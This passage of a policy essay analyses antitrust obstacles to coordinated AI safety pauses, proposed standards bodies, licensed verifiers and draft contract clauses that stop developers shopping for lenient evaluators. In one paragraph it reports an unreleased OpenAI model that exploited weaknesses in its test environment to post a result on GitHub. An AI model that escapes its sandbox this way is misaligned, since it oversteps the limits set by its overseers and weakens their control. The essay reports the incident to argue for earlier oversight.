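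This distinction is weaker than it appears. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the association had relied on that kind of danger to the public. The remaining difference is the scale of the harm, but the 1978 ruling did not depend on how many people a bad bridge might kill. A judge who believed that a model could kill millions might still distinguish the case, but a developer would take a large risk by relying on that possibility.

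Some antitrust experts would not want judges to weigh safety against lost competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected experts' views on whether safety cooperation needs special treatment. One thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from doing so, and that if it were allowed, they could then be asked to weigh many other social and economic goals. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In one case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

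Developers might do better to argue that common tests improve competition. If customers can't judge a model's safety, a reliable certificate helps a careful developer win business from a careless one. That argument supports shared tests, and perhaps refusing to certify a model that fails them, but it doesn't justify making a developer pause when its model has passed.

### The European rule

The corresponding EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the Commission applied to IACS under its old number, Article 81. It prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit or control production, technical development or investment. A pause in AI development could easily limit all three. Prohibited agreements are void, so a developer that kept training could challenge the contract in Europe too.

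Article 101 also contains a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits as well as customers' lower electricity bills.

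That decision is a better precedent for AI developers than the engineers' case, because the Commission accepted that an agreement to stop making something could benefit society. But the manufacturers still had good reason to develop better machines, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to stop developing better models. A pause limited to models with a demonstrated danger would fit the exception better than a general slowdown. The EU's competition chief may be hard to persuade in either case, because they have argued that competition in AI mitigates risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

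### Subscribers sue four developers

The legal risk became more concrete after the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the antitrust problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay the other three labs were responding to. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them.

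Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They also argue that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, and cite as evidence the July letter in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

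The plaintiffs object to collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, as Fortune reports in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

As Huamani describes it, the case relies heavily on public statements. An essay followed by three endorsements could be a proposal and its acceptance, but each executive could also have agreed for independent reasons. Saying that progress should slow down does not commit a company to a date or a limit on training. Contracts with a mutual auditor would be much easier to attack on this point, because they would put the commitments in writing.

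### Guidance from the agencies

The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could explain which safety agreements they would accept. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to withdrawing longstanding policy in the last weeks of an administration. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

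On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations as examples. According to Felstead, several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

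The inquiry has apparently produced no new guidelines. The agencies were still revising the old ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested that the agencies answer individual requests. In a business review letter, for example, the Department of Justice tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement.

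A favourable letter would make a pause legally safer, but it would not stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. It would probably help most with cooperation that is already fairly easy to defend, such as sharing test methods. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for such work than the debate suggests.

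### An exemption or a legal duty

Congress could go further and exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law, which could also block private lawsuits. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

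Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new companies out while the exemption let established ones cooperate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) also dismisses the request as a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

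Ferguson's concern is reasonable. A start-up would find an expensive evaluation harder to afford than OpenAI would, and four leaders that could lawfully agree to slow down would have less to fear from one another. But the concern applies much more to a broad exemption than to a narrow one. Congress could protect only pauses that follow an independent evaluator's finding, set a time limit, require notice to the agencies and keep price agreements fully subject to antitrust law. Felstead likewise opposes a general exemption for AI labs and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

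Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Shipping law already stops ships without a statutory certificate.

In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. A fixed wait would require little judgement from an evaluator, but if developers had to stop after a failed test, somebody would have to decide what counts as a failure. If the law left that decision to private evaluators and let each developer choose its own, a developer could still look for a more lenient one.

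## The AI standards body and licensed verifiers proposed in 2026

The 2026 plans for outside evaluators differed on whether developers should choose their own evaluator. Some would make every frontier developer answer to a single body, much like the mutual auditor of 2023. Others would have the government license several private verifiers and let each developer hire one, as shipowners hire classification societies.

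### One body for every frontier developer

The best-known plan for a single body came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called on the United States, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

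The body would gain power in stages:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, wherever its developer is based.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. It updates the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes private ones that developers cannot train for.
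4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
5. If the risks become serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier developers.

The benchmarks would determine which developers the scheme covers, but the essay doesn't specify what finding would start a slowdown, who would decide, or what would happen to a developer that refused. It is also vague about how long before release a developer must hand over its model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 30 days as a minimum, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release.

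A test before release can also come too late. Kahn describes an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally, in an environment without access to the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions on where to post a result. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment so that it could post the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI itself decided to pause the model and add safeguards. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body might not have seen the model for months.

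Other AI leaders wanted more than a voluntary start. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the day the agency began work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory and independent audits to check whether companies met the standards.

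### Why stockbrokers obey FINRA

American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore can't join a more lenient competitor. Shipowners have had that option since 1799, when they set up their own register.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought expulsion without such a review probably gave a private organisation too much unsupervised government power. An AI standards body with legal authority to stop a training run might face the same objection. If so, it would need a government agency that could review its orders within days, because a developer could do a lot of training during a long review.

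Critics cited by Kahn also say FINRA has been a fairly lenient regulator. One of its former enforcement chiefs said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A penalty for breaking an AI pause could have the same weakness. In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, which may make it quick to find fault, but failing to label any of them is still a poor result.

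These brokerages had no other regulator to switch to, so competition between regulators can't explain the leniency. Critics blame FINRA's dependence on the industry's fees, and an AI standards body funded the same way could also be lenient.

### From a White House plan to a private one

Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first this looked possible. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it had merit. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under SEC oversight, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

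The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

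OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had apparently not opened as of early December.

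According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, and members disagreed about how much to add to it.

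None of these tasks includes ordering a developer to stop. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority would resemble IACS more than a classification society, because it would write common rules and check the inspectors but leave the inspecting to others. IACS can expel a society, but it can't take a ship out of service.

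The candidates for the Authority's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. Barnes knows the subject well, but METR evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic and would presumably want the Authority's accreditation. As adviser, she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors. It was not clear whether the companies had approached every candidate.

The working group did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, although the Authority's benchmarks could bring them in later. Companies outside the group have also complained. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. IACS faced a similar complaint under competition law and settled it by opening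 its membership and sharing its technical documents.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. Each company puts controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

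Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord.

The accord provides very little of what a joint pause would need. An auditor that finds a serious problem reports to the board of the company that hired it, and the accord does not oblige anyone to warn the other five companies. No company promises to stop when its own model fails, let alone when a competitor's does. The accord allows for later laws based on the same four steps, so the companies may be building an auditing system that a government could eventually use. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people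 to oversee the arrangement.

### Licensed verifiers that developers can choose

The main alternative to a single body predates Hassabis's essay. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-wrote Anthropic's June essay on pausing, described it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, and requires AI companies to hire one. The regulators compete on cost and on better ways of checking, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

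Dean Ball, a policy analyst who briefly worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, supervised by a government commission, would certify developers and audit them every year, and could withdraw their certificates. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

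Legislators have taken up the idea under the name independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed verifiers, and Connecticut's pilot allows up to five.

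The table compares these plans on the points that matter most for evaluator switching.

| Plan | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody, because there is only one | Mostly the industry | Eventually, no release in the US; possibly a joint slowdown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | Not settled | No powers announced |
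| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The company's board committee hears about it |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a list | Usually the developer | The verifier refuses or withdraws a certificate |

Under Ball's plan, a developer that lost its certificate would lose its legal protection but could keep training. Its position would resemble that of a shipowner whose ship loses class but who can manage without insurance. A developer would care more about such a loss under Hadfield and Clark's version, where the law requires it to have a regulator.

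### Whether the developer would be hiring its own referee

Critics of licensed verifiers object that developers would choose and pay the people who judge them. Suppose Connecticut licenses five verifiers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly certifying a particular dangerous model. A developer that can hire only one has a 20% chance of getting the certificate. If it can try each in turn until one agrees, and their mistakes are independent, its chance is

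1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Nobody in this example is corrupt. If some verifiers also become more lenient to win clients, the odds get worse.

Defenders of the idea reply that the government sets the standard and can withdraw a licence, so a verifier that certifies bad models risks its whole business. They also argue that private bodies can hire experts whom a government agency can't afford, and change their tests faster than an agency can change its rules. The second argument has some force. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

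The threat to withdraw a licence works only if the government can tell a lax verifier from a strict one. Port inspectors detain hundreds of ships a year, enough to compare the larger classification societies. An AI catastrophe would be much rarer, so a careless verifier could go years without one. The government would have to judge verifiers on smaller failures or repeat some of their tests.

Other critics would require developers to carry liability insurance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with larger damages for developers whose models cause small accidents that could have been much worse. An insurer loses money if it relies on a careless evaluator, so it has more reason than the developer to choose a strict one. But the largest AI losses are hard to insure, and a developer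 could still look for a more lenient insurer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory picked a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the regulator.

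Under the existing system, audit reports put only 7% of factories above the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from their chimneys, while independent measurements found that 59% were above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where an auditor would put them to make the factory look legal with a believable figure.

The trial covered 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them:

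- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers went back to measure a random sample of the same sources of pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported honestly for the pool while continuing to file false reports for factories that paid them directly. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

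The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from factories far above the limits, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could punish factories that failed, and they might have changed nothing without that power.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Copying only the cheapest part would be risky. For example, a central pool means an auditor no longer depends directly on one client, but if clients can still choose among auditors, the lenient ones will get more work.

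All four changes could carry over to AI, some more easily than others. The industry funding that Hassabis proposes could go into a pool, and the Standards Authority could assign the auditors it accredits. Random assignment is harder when only a handful of evaluators can test a frontier model and some of them specialise in biology or hacking, but the Authority could draw at random among those with the right skills. Random assignment would limit the competition between verifiers that Hadfield and Clark want, so payments from the pool would have to reward accuracy, as they did in Gujarat's second year.

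Re-checks might be the most useful change. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model and skews 5 of the results to please the developer. If a second evaluator repeats 10 of the tests at random, it has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those 5. An evaluator that expected to work for the pool for years would be taking a large risk by skewing results.

But an engineer can measure soot again and get roughly the right answer, while two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as METR and Anthropic did over the early-warning threshold. Gujarat's reforms deal with auditors who know the truth and don't report it, and would do much less about tests that miss a dangerous capability.

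### What evaluators can do now

Today's AI evaluators are in some ways more independent than Gujarat's auditors were. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. It relies on donations, so a developer can't threaten to take its fee elsewhere. But a developer can still withdraw the access METR needs to do its work.

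Evaluators now see more of the developers' work than they did in 2023, but no published agreement lets one order a developer to stop.

Government institutes don't have that power either. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither started out as a regulator. Their staff can work with classified information about weapons, which most private evaluators can't. According to 李, some members of the group planning the Standards Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to run the tests frontier models now need.

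In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose that auditors examine a whole AI company, including its security and how it makes decisions, and not just one model. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit with limited access, roughly like most evaluations so far. At the highest, auditors verify continuously, and well enough to catch a developer that is trying to deceive them. Verification at this level could support a treaty between rival countries.

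A private pause would need something near the top of that scale. In an ordinary safety audit, the developer usually wants to know what is wrong with its model. But during a pause, a developer could overtake everyone who had stopped by secretly continuing to train, so the auditor would have to assume it might try.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration used an export order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. The order reportedly affected Fable 5. Weeks of tense negotiation followed. OpenAI, worried that the same could happen to it, held back GPT-5.6 until the government approved it.

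The government could act without a contract with Anthropic, proof that Anthropic had broken a promise, or a court award of damages. The government also changed the behaviour of a second developer that the order did not cover. A private evaluator could have that effect only if the second developer had already agreed to stop.

The order has serious faults as a model for a pause, though. The companies had no rulebook, so Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger or end a freeze. An export order also mainly restricts who can receive a technology, so it is not a natural way to stop a company from training a stronger model at home.

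Whether a government uses its power to stop AI developers also depends on what it wants at the time. Three months after the freeze, on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. A developer deciding whether to pause could not have predicted from the June order what the same administration would do in September.

### Amodei's plan for a law

The law Amodei proposed in November would make this power more predictable. Besides letting the government block risky training, it would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

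Under this plan, outside evaluators would supply much of the evidence, but the government would decide whether a developer may train a model. Nobody would need to sue a developer for breach of contract, and switching evaluators would be less useful because a favourable report would not guarantee permission. Switching could still help a developer if the government had no experts of its own, because it would then depend on the evaluators' findings, as many flag states depend on the classification societies they are supposed to supervise.

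*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that Sacks, who had preferred Hassabis's industry body to direct government regulation, called them "regulatory capture". A law based on them looks unlikely soon, because Trump is against legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

### OpenAI's yardstick for a limit

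OpenAI proposed a different kind of trigger. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross shared limits on their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a series of such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

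Pachocki would measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three successive pieces of text would have a log-perplexity of 0.77, using natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

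*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores OpenAI published for its own models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8, and he describes a more recent model that scored about 0.76.

Perplexity is useful as a trigger because a developer can measure it with little compute during training, long before release, and a number is less open to dispute than an evaluator's opinion that a danger is "plausible". But the score differs by only about 0.04 between the start of those new abilities and the recent model. It also depends on the text used and how the developer splits it into tokens. A shared limit would therefore need a common set of secret texts and an independent party to run the measurement.

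Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Gaming is a serious problem because a developer near the limit would want a worse score. Suppose it cut every probability in a model's predictions by 5% and spread the missing 5% thinly over all the possible next pieces of text. The same answer would almost always rank first, so the model would be nearly as useful. But its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.05, enough to move it from 0.76 to 0.81. An evaluator with full access to the model could probably find and undo the change, but one that received only the score could not.

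Kaplan also objects that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. This can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could stop just short of the limit and keep improving its model this way, perhaps for months.

These objections count against perplexity as the only trigger for a pause. It would be more useful as a trigger for an inspection. When a ship's special survey falls due, the owner must let a surveyor measure the steel, even if nothing suggests it has corroded. A developer that reached a perplexity limit would likewise have to stop until an evaluator had examined the model and its safeguards. If the developer could choose the evaluator then, it would have the same reason to look for a lenient one as a shipowner with a survey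 due.

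## A transfer rule for AI evaluators, tested on an example

A contract could make it pointless for a developer to change evaluators during a pause. Developers are signing audit contracts now because the six companies in the White House accord each have until 31 December to hire an external auditor. None of the companies' five dated commitments covers a later change of auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

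Most AI evaluations take place under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that standard terms could help prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. IACS's transfer procedure, PR1A, is a good model for one of those terms.

### The draft clauses

Every developer and evaluator in the scheme would sign the clauses below, and developers could hire only evaluators that had signed. A stop order is an evaluator's instruction to pause work after a failed test.

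1. A stop order covers the model that failed, every copy of it, and every later model that the developer builds from its weights, its outputs or the same training method. The order stays in force whoever evaluates the developer.
2. A developer that wants to change evaluator must first let the old one finish any evaluation that has begun.
3. The old evaluator sends the new one a list of open orders and unfinished fixes within two working days, and all its test records within a month. The new evaluator reads the records and runs its own tests before it approves any work.
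4. Only the evaluator that issued a stop order, or an appeal panel, may lift it. The order states in writing what the model must do to pass.
5. When the developer reports a fix, the evaluator has two weeks to retest the model. If the evaluator misses that deadline or keeps the order in place, the developer may appeal, and the panel decides within three weeks. The order stands in the meantime.
6. A developer may leave the scheme on 12 months' notice. Any order issued before it leaves stays in force until the evaluator or the panel lifts it.
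7. A public register lists every stop order, change of evaluator and notice to leave on the day it happens.

The deadlines in clause 3 come from IACS. If the losing society is late, PR1A lets the gaining society use the losing society's status information passed on by the owner. Clause 3 has no such exception, but a developer with no open orders loses little by waiting for the records, because its old evaluator can still approve its work.

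Clause 4 is stricter than PR1A, which gives the losing society the final decision only on overdue items for ships at least 15 years old. Unlike a condition of class, a stop order has no due date, because the evaluator has already found the model too dangerous to work on. Clause 2 deals with owners like the one who left Lloyd's Register within an hour of hearing about four major repairs. A developer could still leave before an evaluation began, but the new evaluator would receive the old test records and have to run its own tests.

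The clauses still allow second opinions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to host several evaluators and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Under clause 4, a second evaluator could publish its disagreement and give evidence to the panel, but could not restart the work.

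*Who Can Say No?* warns that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a lab facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. Clause 6 deals with withdrawal. To cover restructuring, each developer would also have to promise not to pass a stopped model to a subsidiary or buyer that had not signed the contract. If a developer broke that promise, the evaluator could sue the developer, but probably not the buyer.

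### A 12-week pause

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model fails a test, and the evaluator orders a 12-week pause. If the developer secretly keeps training while its competitors stop, it gains $100 million a week, or $1.2 billion in all. The contract sets a penalty of $500 million for a breach, and the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting one. The expected penalty is 0.8 × $500 million = $400 million, so the developer would gain $800 million on average by breaching the contract.

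Now suppose that customers and insurers act on the evaluator's finding, as they do in shipping, and that this costs a developer $1.5 billion if the evaluator catches it. The expected cost of breach becomes

0.8 × ($0.5 billion + $1.5 billion) = $1.6 billion.

That is $400 million more than the gain, so the pause holds. Customers and insurers account for three quarters of the expected cost.

If a second evaluator with looser tests can clear the model after three weeks, the developer can switch to it, pause for three weeks instead of 12, and save $900 million. Switching breaks no promise, so a larger penalty for breaches would make no difference, and customers would see a valid approval. Even if the second evaluator had only a one in ten chance of clearing the model, trying it would be worth $90 million on average.

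Clause 4 removes that saving because the new evaluator cannot lift the order. Clause 6 removes the saving from leaving. If orders lapsed on departure and the notice period were four weeks, the developer could resume in week five and save $800 million.

But an appeal that succeeded after three weeks would save the same $900 million as the switch, so developers would spend heavily to win appeals. If a developer could help choose the panel, it could look for lenient panellists instead of a lenient evaluator. The scheme should draw panellists by lot from a standing list, appoint them for fixed terms, and exclude anyone a signatory pays.

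The contract could also take away the gain from a breach by barring the developer from using anything it trained during the pause. The developer would then keep the $1.2 billion only if it escaped detection, so its expected gain would be $240 million, less than the $400 million expected penalty. The pause would hold even if no customer or insurer reacted. But the developer's researchers would remember what they had learned. If that knowledge was worth half the gain, a breach would again be profitable, with an expected net gain of $320 million. A court might also refuse to order the developer to shelve the model.

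### Changing one assumption at a time

The pause in the example holds by a fairly small margin. Each of the last three rows below changes one assumption in the case where customers and insurers react.

| Case | Gain from breach | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | Breach pays by $800 million |
| Penalty, lost customers and lost cover | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | Pause holds |
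| A rival outside the scheme makes each week worth $150 million | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion | Breach pays by $200 million |
| Chance of detection falls to 50% | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | Breach pays by $200 million |
| Pause lasts 20 weeks | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | Breach pays by $400 million |

A rival outside the scheme makes each week more valuable to a paused developer, which loses ground to a company that never stopped. Breaking the pause becomes profitable once a week is worth about $133 million. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In a race of three labs, each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.083, or 0.106 in a race of four. If a rule binds every lab, a reduction of 0.0025 is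 enough. Gan's inputs are assumptions, but the model shows why a developer might accept a pause that covers every lab and break one that does not.

Under the same model, $100 million a week could be much too low. By its formula, a 12-week head start over two equal competitors raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%. That increase is worth $1.2 billion if the prize is worth about $25 billion. The real prize may be far larger, since *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. With a prize of $250 billion, a lab would gain about $12 billion from a breach, so an expected cost of $1.6 billion would not deter it.

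How much an outside rival matters also depends on how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. In its model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. Both times are longer than 12 weeks, so a short pause might survive a rival that is well behind, but would be much harder to sustain against one that is level.

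*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that all six signatories of the White House accord are American. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. A contract cannot bind Chinese developers, but it can delay the risk that the labs that sign will stop alone. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as many treaties do.

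The penalty no longer deters a breach once the chance of detection falls below 60%. At 50%, it would have to rise from $500 million to more than $900 million. The 80% in the example may be optimistic. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that the two highest of their four levels of assurance, including the one that could catch a deceptive developer, were not yet feasible. They also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. A pause contract could treat such a refusal as a breach, which would penalise a developer for hiding evidence even if the evaluator never found it.

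The gain from a breach grows with the length of the pause, but the penalty stays at $500 million, so a breach becomes profitable after 16 weeks. The contract could instead charge $125 million for each week of breach. With an 80% chance of detection, the average penalty would be $100 million a week, which cancels the gain however long the pause lasts.

Even a weekly charge might have to rise over time. In Gan's model of two countries, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, and the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every year. A week of secret training would therefore achieve about twice as much after a year as at the start. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8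 months, and doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start.

Alaga and Schuett warn that developers that obey a long pause might keep improving their methods on small models and then make a sudden leap when they regain full computing power. A contract could require developers to restart in stages, with a test at each stage.

### How a model differs from a ship

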